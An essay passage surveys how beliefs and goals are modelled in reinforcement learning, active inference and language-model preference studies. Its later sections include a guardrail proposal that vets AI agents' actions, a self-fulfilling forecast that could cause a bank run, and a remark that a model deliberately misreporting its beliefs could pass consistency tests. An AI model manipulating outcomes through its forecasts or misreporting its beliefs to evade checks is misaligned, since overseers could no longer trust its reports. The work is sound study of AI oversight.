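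Levine's diagnosis is that the agent reasons as if it had some control over the world's dynamics, meaning the probabilities with which acts lead to results. An agent with even a little control of that kind would use it to remove unlikely disasters. The repair is to hold these probabilities fixed and let the supposition of success change only the probabilities of the acts. Among all the distributions that leave the world alone, the agent looks for the one closest to the result of full conditioning. This amounts to maximising

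Σ π(act) × E[r | act] + τH(π)

where π(act) is the probability of choosing the act, E[r | act] is its expected reward, and H(π) is the entropy of π, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its choices. The solution is

π(act) ∝ exp(E[r | act] / τ)

The gamble's weight at a temperature of 1 is now exp(−3.5), or 0.03, and the agent takes it only 1 per cent of the time.

The same correction applies to longer plans. The agent works backwards from the last step, giving each situation s a value V(s) and each act in it a value Q(s, act). With s′ for the next situation, and leaving out the temperature,

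Full conditioning: Q(s, act) = r(s, act) + log E[exp V(s′)]

Repaired: Q(s, act) = r(s, act) + E[V(s′)]

The first formula lets one very good possibility outweigh many bad ones, and the second takes an ordinary average. The repaired agent is therefore close to an expected-utility maximiser with some randomness added, and it becomes one as the temperature approaches zero. The survey calls the original optimism an artifact of exact inference, "not a feature". But the repair works by ruling out the inference that the method was named for, so the reward now affects only choices, as in ordinary decision theory.

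*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) argues instead that the exponential of the reward isn't the probability that an act is optimal. Suppose the gamble is a machine that either always pays 3 or always pays −10, and the agent considers the two equally likely. The probability that playing it is the best policy is 50 per cent, but full conditioning gives 79 per cent and the repaired formula gives 1 per cent.

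This matters if the agent can play many times. Over 100 rounds, the safe act pays 100 in total. Trying the machine once and continuing only if it pays 3 is worth 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × (−10 + 99), or 194.5. An agent that applies the repaired formula to each round separately will usually take a long time to try the machine. More generally, according to the 2023 paper, agents built on the exponential can do badly even in simple environments if success requires sustained exploration.

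### Goals as expected observations

Active inference, a theory of the brain developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues, holds that an organism constantly predicts what it will sense and tries to reduce the error in its predictions. It can revise a prediction or act to make it true. The theory therefore represents preferred observations as ones the organism expects in advance. *Hierarchical Active Inference* (2018) equates the value of an outcome with the logarithm of its prior probability, so no separate representation of value is needed.

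When we apply this rule to the gamble, the logarithms of the prior probabilities differ by as much as the rewards do, so the agent expects to receive 3 with probability 0.88, 1 with probability 0.12 and −10 with probability of about 0.000002.

The agent can't simply condition on these expectations. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* (2020) considers an agent that first draws a goal from its desired distribution and then infers which act would have led to it. Such an agent chooses goals by how desirable they are, without considering whether it can achieve them. Our agent would gamble 88 per cent of the time, even if the chance of winning were one in a million, because only the gamble can pay 3.

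Current models instead score each plan by its expected free energy, and the lower the score, the more probable the plan. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, define it for each future step as

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity − novelty

Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent expects to be about what it will observe, even if it knew which state it was in. Novelty is how much it expects to learn about how the world works. Risk measures how far the agent's predictions differ from its preferences:

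risk = Σ Q(s) × log [Q(s) / P*(s)]

Here Q(s) is the probability that the plan will lead to state s, according to the agent's model of the world, and P*(s) is the probability of s in its preference distribution. For the safe act, Q assigns probability 1 to the payment of 1, so the risk is log(1 / 0.12), or about 2.1. For the gamble, the risk is about 5.9, mostly because the agent predicts a loss of 10 with probability one half and its preference distribution gives that loss almost no probability. If nothing is ambiguous or novel, and each plan's probability is proportional to the exponential of minus its score, the agent gambles about 2 per cent of the time. The agent avoids the optimism because its preferences do not affect its predictions.

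Probabilities are still an odd way to write a goal. Suppose a preference distribution gives coffee 0.8 and tea 0.2. A plan that always leads to coffee has a risk of log(1 / 0.8), or 0.22, while a plan that leads to tea a fifth of the time and coffee otherwise has a risk of zero. An agent that maximises expected utility and prefers coffee would always choose coffee, but this agent tries to match the distribution. Its risk measure favours a spread of outcomes, which is also why it gambles 2 per cent of the time instead of 1.

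Torresan and colleagues tested how much the form of the preferences matters. Their agents had to cross a three-by-three grid from the top left corner to the bottom right without knowing in advance what their moves would do. Some agents had a "hard" goal, which put nearly all the probability on one square, and others had a "soft" goal, which spread the probability over several squares. In each group, some agents also had a different preference distribution for each step, which marked out a route. This made four kinds of agent, with ten agents of each kind, and each agent had 200 attempts.

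All the agents with hard goals and a route succeeded on every attempt from the eighth onwards. Success rates for agents without a route dropped sharply around the fiftieth attempt, then recovered to at least 60 per cent on most attempts. But these agents eventually found all six successful paths and learned more about the grid, so they might cope better if something blocked one of them. The test is tiny, but it shows that goals can influence beliefs in a harmless way, by determining where an agent goes and so what it has a chance to learn.

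### Is there any desire left?

Many supporters of active inference have said that it does away with desire. On their account, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry and therefore expects itself to press. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object that one prediction can't serve as both a belief and a desire.

Their argument concerns precision, the weight the brain gives to a prediction compared with the evidence against it. Suppose my hand is at my side and I want to grasp a mug 30 centimetres away. On the prediction-only account, I move by predicting that my hand is already at the mug, and I must give that prediction a high weight, or I would correct it to match what I feel. With a weight of 0.9 on the prediction and 0.1 on what I feel, my estimate puts my hand 27 centimetres from where it is. If someone then nudges my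 arm, I cannot notice and compensate. But people monitor and correct their movements as they move. In 2026, *Active inference and speech motor control* raised the same difficulty about speech.

Yon and colleagues also point to addiction, in which some people expect no pleasure from a drug and still feel a strong compulsion to take it. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder can feel driven to do things they believe will have no effect. Both cases are hard to describe without separating what a person expects from what moves them to act.

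Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, reply that this confuses two kinds of model. Models of motor control, which explain how an arm carries out a movement, need not contain desires. Models of decisions do contain terms for what an agent desires and how strongly, even though these terms are called beliefs in the mathematics. Smith and colleagues simulate an agent that leaves a dark room, a standard challenge to the theory because darkness is so easy to predict. The agent can leave to seek information or to seek reward, and the model distinguishes the two drives.

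Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) argue in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* that a predictive agent can believe one thing and want another, as Hume's view requires. Their example is an agent that prefers seeing red to seeing blue. It explores, finds only blue, and correctly concludes that it lives in a blue world. It still prefers red, because the model represents its beliefs about the world separately from its preferred observations.

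I think this reply succeeds for the decision models, because calling a distribution a belief doesn't make it work like one. A probability distribution can represent a forecast or a target, just as a preorder can represent plausibility or preference. But having a distribution for each isn't enough if the agent revises both in the same way. Junker and colleagues discuss a 2021 method by Noor Sajid and co-authors in which an agent learns its preferences by counting what it observes. They compare the agent to a visitor who orders at random in an Italian village, notices that he has had spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and concludes that he must like it. In the original simulations, agents that met obstacles more often than the goal learned to seek out obstacles. An agent that learned this way in the blue world would come to prefer blue.

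Other defenders of active inference try to explain desire rather than treat it as a separate kind of state. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, appeal to "first priors", predictions that take priority over others. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, argues that the division between belief and desire is unnecessary, and treats desire as an inference, guided by feeling, about how much confidence to place in possible actions. But if a climber's body temperature falls to 34 degrees, her body needs both an accurate estimate of 34 to respond properly and a target of 37 that the cold doesn't revise. Whatever we call the target, it has the direction of fit of a desire.

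Researchers who build these agents still disagree about where goals belong in the model. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes preferred outcomes as prior beliefs that constrain planning. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) expands the agent's model with a preference distribution and terms that make the agent seek information, so that planning becomes ordinary inference in the expanded model. *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) instead treats information-seeking as a constraint on inference, and argues that desired outcomes "should not be viewed as a priori knowledge".

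Where the goal is stored matters less than what it can change. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) says that control as inference cleanly separates the goal from the model of the world, because it keeps the model unbiased and adds the optimality variable from outside, while active inference builds the bias into the model. But the agent that gambled 79 per cent of the time also had an unbiased model, and its predictions became biased only when it conditioned on success. A designer therefore has to keep the goal from biasing the predictions that the agent uses to compare its acts.

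### A predictor without goals

A more drastic safeguard is to build a system that only predicts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two components. One generates theories that explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Developers would train it to explain what people do, not to imitate or please them. Bengio and colleagues want it to help human scientists, help researchers build more capable AI safely, and act as a guardrail that checks what other AI agents propose to do.

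Their reason is that nobody yet knows how to give a powerful agent goals that reliably prevent unwanted behaviour. They also expect more computing power to make their system safer, because its training objective has a single best solution, the correct conditional probabilities, and more computation should bring the system closer to it. This argument supports a research plan and is not based on test results.

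The guardrail compares a predicted probability of harm with a limit that people set, and that limit expresses a preference. If the Scientist AI gives an agent's proposed action a 2 per cent chance of serious harm and the operators tolerate at most 1 per cent, the guardrail blocks the action. By expected utility, 1 per cent is the right limit if the harm would be 99 times as bad as success would be good. People also have to say what counts as harm, and Bengio and colleagues think it appears impossible to define right and wrong behaviour formally without listing every case. The problem of specifying goals therefore remains, but it moves to the people who write the questions and set the limits. That is an improvement if they can inspect and change both.

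Predictions can also influence what they predict. Suppose that forecasting a 98 per cent chance of a bank run makes depositors panic, so that the chance really is 98 per cent, while forecasting a 5 per cent chance keeps them calm, so that the chance is 5 per cent. Both forecasts are accurate, but if the system's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, its average penalty is 0.10 for the first forecast and 0.20 for the second. A system given no goal except accuracy would therefore cause the panic if it learned to reduce this penalty through the effects of its own forecasts.

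Bengio and colleagues anticipate this problem, using elections as their example. They would keep the training objective independent of the system's interactions with the real world, and ask the system what would happen if it didn't exist or had no effect on anything. A second copy of the system could withhold answers that would influence events in unacceptable ways. When the system is asked about a world without its forecast, it is no longer rewarded for causing a panic, but its answer may be wrong about the actual world, where depositors do read the forecast.

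A third difficulty is that a scientist has to choose experiments. Bengio and colleagues argue that probabilistic predictions are enough to design good ones, without an agent trained to seek reward. But Junker and colleagues note that an active inference agent without preferred outcomes still acts, choosing whatever reduces its uncertainty most. The most informative experiment on a virus could be very dangerous. A system that only recommends experiments is safer than one that carries them out, provided the people who read its recommendations also consider the danger.

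A user can turn a good predictor into a planner by asking what would follow from each possible act and choosing the act with the best predicted results. The form of the question matters a great deal. For example, if a gamble is as likely to lose 10 as to win 3, the predictor will give those odds when asked what will happen if we gamble. But when asked what we did, supposing that our plan succeeded, it will answer that we probably gambled, even though the gamble loses on average.

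## Can an AI system's beliefs and preferences be told apart from its behaviour?

A designer who writes an agent's predictions and goals into separate parts of a program can tell them apart, but someone who sees only what the agent does has to infer both. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical AI system that asks patients too few questions. The system may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may count each question as a burden on the patient, and its developers need to know which before they can fix the problem.

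### One choice, two explanations

Suppose the walker takes her umbrella, though carrying it lowers her utility by 2. She might give rain a probability of 0.3 and stand to lose 10 from a soaking, or give rain a probability of 0.6 and stand to lose 5. Either way she expects to lose 3 by going without, so both explain her choice. Offering her lighter or heavier umbrellas wouldn't show which is right, because in both cases she would carry any umbrella that lowered her utility by less than 3.

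Other choices would separate the two explanations:

| Choice | If rain is 0.3 and a soaking costs 10 | If rain is 0.6 and a soaking costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella or leave it? | Carry (−2 against −3) | Carry (−2 against −3) |
| Win a prize if it rains, or if a fair coin lands heads? | Coin | Rain |
| Carry a golf umbrella that costs 3, or toss a fair coin to decide whether she gets soaked? | Golf umbrella (−3 against −5) | Toss (−2.5 against −3) |

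The bet on rain reveals her belief only if she values the prize equally in rain and in dry weather, and the coin toss reveals how much she minds getting soaked only if she believes the coin is fair. Both tests also assume that she maximises expected utility. An observer can't take this for granted with an AI system, so how the system turns its beliefs and goals into actions is a third unknown.

### Working backwards from behaviour to goals

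Inverse reinforcement learning takes an agent's policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published an early method in 2000. One hope is that machines could learn what people want by watching them, without anyone having to write it down.

The usual methods for inferring preferences from behaviour assume that the agent knows, as the observer does, how each act changes the world. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.3 and carrying an umbrella has a disutility of 2 for the walker. An observer who sees her take it concludes that a soaking has a disutility of at least 2 / 0.3, or about 6.7. If she believes the chance is 0.6, the disutility of a soaking might be only 3.4.

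Many methods for inferring preferences from behaviour allow for mistakes by assuming that better acts are exponentially more probable, as in control as inference. But people's mistakes are often systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that if an agent may be irrational in any way, its behaviour doesn't rule out any goals. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's biases, including any false beliefs. For every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward.

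The walker's behaviour therefore fits all of these descriptions:

- She hates getting wet and plans well.
- She loves getting wet and always does what is worst by her own lights.
- She wants nothing, and picks up umbrellas by reflex.
- All she wants, at each moment, is to do exactly what she does.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest description doesn't favour the sensible one. They measure a description's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any description that fits an agent must determine its policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy. The reflex description and the description on which she wants only to do what she does are hardly more complex than the policy, since a short program can construct either from the policy. A realistic account of her goals and biases is probably longer than either. The description on which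 she loves getting wet is about as complex as the one on which she hates it, because it only reverses the signs in both the reward function and the planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann admit that this argument depends on the choice of programming language, and they call two of its main steps "semi-formal". They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what the agent is likely to want or how it is likely to reason. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational. Lewis relied on one when he chose the interpretation that would make a person's attitudes reasonable for someone who had lived that person's life. It is less clear which assumptions suit a machine that has had no such life.

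Later work has measured the ambiguity more exactly. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows which reward functions remain possible given each of several kinds of evidence, such as an agent's behaviour or its comparisons between courses of events. Combining kinds of evidence, or watching the same agent in several tasks, can remove some of the ambiguity. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out which reward functions remain possible under each of the most common models of how agents choose. They also state exactly how far an agent can depart from each model before the observer draws false conclusions about its reward.

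The preferences an observer infers from an agent's choices depend on the assumed model of how it chooses. Suppose an agent chooses A over B 73 per cent of the time. If its choices follow the exponential rule with a temperature of 1, A is better for it than B by 1 unit. If the temperature is 10, A is better by 10 units. An agent that never made mistakes would choose A every time, and the observer would learn only that A is better.

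A few methods infer an agent's biases and preferences together. Armstrong and Mindermann describe how Evans and co-authors used Bayesian inference in 2015 to detect short-sighted planning and a bias towards immediate rewards while also estimating what the agent wanted. Suppose a man sets his alarm every evening for six the next morning, and switches it off each time it rings. If we treat all mistakes as random, he seems to prefer sleeping late, and we can't explain why he sets the alarm. We can explain both acts by saying that he wants to get up early but has a bias towards immediate comfort.

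These methods work because they allow for only a few kinds of bias. When two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, observing more of it doesn't change their relative probability, which depends only on the observer's starting assumptions.

### Recovering beliefs from a capable agent

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goals from its policy and knowledge of how the world works. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead infer how the world works from a policy and known goals. Their agent accepts any goal from a large class, and the observer asks what it would do for each one.

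Suppose a robot can press a button that turns on a green light with some unknown probability. The observer lets it choose between two goals for 100 presses, getting more than k green lights or getting at most k. The robot's first move commits it to one of them. If it commits to "more than k" for every k up to 29 and to "at most k" from 30 on, the chance of a green light is about 0.3. Savage's comparisons between rain and a numbered lottery narrowed down a probability in the same way.

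The theorem covers agents that succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, for every goal that combines up to n successive steps. If P is the true probability that an act leads from one state to another, the error in the observer's estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If the true probability is 0.3, the estimate recovered from the behaviour of an agent that is 90 per cent as successful as the best one at goals of 101 steps is off by at most 0.07. At 10,001 steps, the error is at most about 0.02, even for an agent that is only 10 per cent as successful as the best one. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If the true probability is 0.001, the error for the 101-step agent can be almost five times that.

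The proof assumes that the world has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and that its probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the current state completely and follows a policy without randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state or whose policies involve randomness. But Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is only good at goals it can reach with its next act, no method can recover any of the probabilities from its policy.

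They also tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 acts. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The average error was still low, and it shrank with longer goals at about the rate the theorem predicts.

The theorem is about the information in a policy. Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent uses this information to plan, or that it knows what the observer has recovered. They suggest a variant that comes closer to recovering the agent's beliefs. If the agent pursues its goals nearly as well as possible according to its own model of the world, the same procedure recovers that model, even if it is false.

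This variant depends entirely on the agent adopting the goals it receives. A robot that likes green lights and ignores its instructions always commits to "more than k", so the observer concludes that it expects the light to turn green every time. A robot that did expect this and followed its instructions would make the same commitments. The original theorem excludes both robots because both would often fail, which an observer could discover from the results. The variant allows false beliefs, so failure no longer counts against the observer's interpretation.

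### Fitting utilities to language models

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT learn to continue text, and further training turns them into assistants. They are convenient to study because an experimenter can ask the same question many times in fresh conversations.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made them answer with only "A" or "B". In the version that they presented at the NeurIPS conference, Mazeika and colleagues put each question to a model 20 times, 10 in each order. They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and looked for the values that best fit the choices:

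P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than z standard deviations above its average. If the average utility is 1 for x and 0 for y, and both utilities have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0 per cent of the preferences that the researchers had held back from the fitting, compared with 50.3 per cent for a program that answered at random. More capable models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of options formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The value larger models placed on a lottery was also closer to its expected utility. When asked open-ended questions, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility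 more than 60 per cent of the time.

These choices clearly have a structure, but the fitted numbers reflect beliefs as well as preferences. The outcomes are short descriptions that many possible worlds satisfy, so on Jeffrey's account their values depend on what the model thinks would come with them. In the study, for example, models valued a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 at roughly the probability-weighted average of their values for the individual candidates. That value could change because the model's political preferences changed or because a new opinion poll changed its estimate of each candidate's chances. Bolker's transformation shows that a ranking of such propositions doesn't fully separate belief from desire. Lotteries with stated odds are better evidence of preferences, provided that the model accepts the odds.

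The most widely discussed findings were exchange rates between lives. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life. One critic repeated a similar comparison of religions and found that GPT-4o valued one atheist life as much as 5.9 Christian lives. When each option also mentioned the people who would die, the figure fell to 1.4. "One person is saved" doesn't specify what happens to everyone else, so the original wording may have measured the model's assumptions as well as its values. Khan (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, raises a similar concern that the results of surveys of models' cultural values can depend on how the survey is designed.

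An AI system's preferences may also not fit a single utility function. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven smaller models with public weights. If a model has one ranking plus some random noise, and chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. The models broke this rule too often for noise to explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same. One model, deciding whom a runaway car should hit, chose to hit an athlete rather than an executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted such choices better than a single ranking did.

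The good fit reported by Mazeika and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because their accuracy score depends only on which option a model chooses more often. Chawla and colleagues also found mixtures in answers to factual questions, such as which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, where the rankings represent beliefs. Their method fits the same kind of ranking to beliefs and preferences, so which of the two a ranking represents depends on the question the researcher asked.

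### Do the preferences affect what models do?

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. Most models chose the short version of a task over the long one more often when the task was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. Preferences were again stronger and more consistent in more capable models. These choices weren't hypothetical, but they don't isolate a preference, because a model that expects to make mistakes in a long list might choose a short one even if it has no aversion to tedium.

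Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work for outcomes they prefer. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Other models judged the results without knowing which outcome was at stake. Work for outcomes the model ranked highly beat work for outcomes it ranked low in 51.2 per cent of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance.

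The models could have done better work, because urging them to try hard produced the better text 76.8 per cent of the time. Perhaps they didn't believe the sponsor's promise, in which case the result is weak evidence of what they want. But promising to fund something harmful made their work worse, so they didn't ignore the sponsor altogether. Training to avoid harmful requests could produce that effect, though, without any belief about where the money would go. The safest conclusion is that a utility function can predict a model's choices between A and B without predicting how hard it will work for A.

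### Do stated probabilities match decisions?

Language models can also report probabilities, and an experimenter can check these reports against the models' decisions. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer difficult questions or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and abstaining scored 0. An agent maximising its expected score should answer only if its probability of being right is at least λ / (1 + λ), which is 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100.

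The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. On a very hard exam, GPT-5-mini reported an average confidence of 67 per cent. With a penalty of 10, an answer at that confidence has an expected score of 0.67 − 0.33 × 10, or −2.63. When the researchers applied the correct rule to the confidence each model had reported, scores rose considerably, so the reported confidence contained useful information that the models weren't using.

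The umbrella problem arises here too. Answering at a penalty of 100 would make sense if GPT-5-mini were more than 99 per cent sure. It would also make sense if the model were 67 per cent sure but gave the stated penalty no more weight than a penalty of 2. The model may also just have a habit of answering. The penalty stated in the prompt becomes part of the model's utility only if the model adopts it.

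Yamin and colleagues avoid this difficulty by making no assumption about which outcomes the model prefers. They gave four models descriptions of patients, asked in one conversation for the probability of a disease, and in another asked the model to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the reported probability is the belief behind the decision, it should pass two tests:

- Among patients with the same reported probability, the decision should give no further information about who is ill.
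- As the reported probability rises, the model should shift towards decisions that are relatively better if the patient is ill.

Suppose a model reports a 0.3 probability of disease for each of 100 patients but diagnoses the disease in only 20 of them. If those 20 turn out to be ill more often than the others, the model's decisions used information that its reports left out. All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed this test to some extent. Adding the decision to the report reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of about 5 per cent for GPT-5 with extended reasoning and 15 per cent for Meta's smaller Llama 4 Scout. The other test produced only one clear failure.

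Yamin and colleagues still need one assumption about preferences, that the value of a decision depends only on whether the patient is ill. If the value could depend on everything in the description, a suitable utility function would explain any behaviour without reference to beliefs. They also prove that an observer who knows nothing more about the utilities can learn no more from the reports, decisions and outcomes than the two tests reveal. A sophisticated model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could pass both tests.

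The most favourable evidence comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They collected 16 responses, some probability judgements and some decisions, about each of 500 cases in three areas (kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments). They tested whether a single number for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict its other responses. For the most capable models, this number ranked cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. In the best models, one reported probability provided more than 90 per cent of this predictive power.

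Smolin and Wilder also gave models the same decision problem in three forms. For example, they told a model to act if the probability was above one third, offered it a bet that would gain 2 points or lose 1, or told it that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, acted at nearly the same probability in all three forms. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would bet. Smolin and Wilder don't call this irrational, because a risk-averse agent would do the same.

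They also found that a model's beliefs can differ between conversations. They had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for probabilities after each attempt. About half the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to produce. Since the evidence was the same each time, what a model believes may be well defined only within one conversation.

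How often a model makes a choice is a poor substitute for asking the model what it believes or prefers. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found that the choice probabilities a model stated differed from those implied by its choices. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 had to choose at random between two acts with given, unequal probabilities, and it picked the likelier act in all 23,040 of its immediate answers. Three leading models behaved similarly until they had access to a randomising tool, which they then used every time, and the frequencies of their choices came close to the given probabilities. Fitted utilities treat a choice that a model makes every time as a strong preference, but the model can have other reasons for making it.

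### Reports and internal states

A person's reports about her beliefs can be dishonest or mistaken, and a language model's reports may not be about its beliefs at all. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes an experiment in which models answered a question, reported their confidence, and later decided whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Their reported confidence predicted this decision much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. A model that says "I am 80 per cent sure" may therefore be partly expressing how ready it is to commit to the answer, which can depend on goals as well as evidence.

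Small models' reports of their own confidence are less reliable. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report nearly maximal confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not their answers are correct. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model could produce such a report, by reading off the strength of the signal that produced its answer or by evaluating the answer separately. Only a separate evaluation would let the model detect a mistake in an answer it had already committed to.

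Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity with a probe, a simple program that learns to predict something from that activity. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that probes detect errors that stated confidence misses. In the commitment experiment, the models' internal activity predicted whether they would abstain before anyone had told them they could. The signals for abstaining and for being right were almost independent, which suggests that a probe might separate two things that a model's stated report combines.

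Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict the utilities they had fitted. The probes were close to chance in a small model and almost as accurate as the utilities themselves in a large one. But a probe learns whatever its training examples contain, so if the fitted utility of an election result combines the model's values with its forecast, a probe that predicts it perfectly will combine them too. Yamin and colleagues make a related point about probes for belief. These usually need people to label statements as true or false, so the probe may reflect knowledge that came from the labels.

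A more informative test is to change the internal state and observe a wide range of choices. Changing a belief about rain should affect every decision that depends on rain, including bets on rain by an agent that doesn't mind getting wet. Changing a dislike of getting wet should also affect decisions about swimming pools and garden hoses, but not which side of a bet on rain the agent takes. Richens and colleagues warn that this reasoning could be circular, because a researcher who expects an agent to adapt sensibly to such changes already assumes that it has a model of what causes what. An incoherent system might respond in some other way, and its response would then not show whether the altered state was a belief or a desire.
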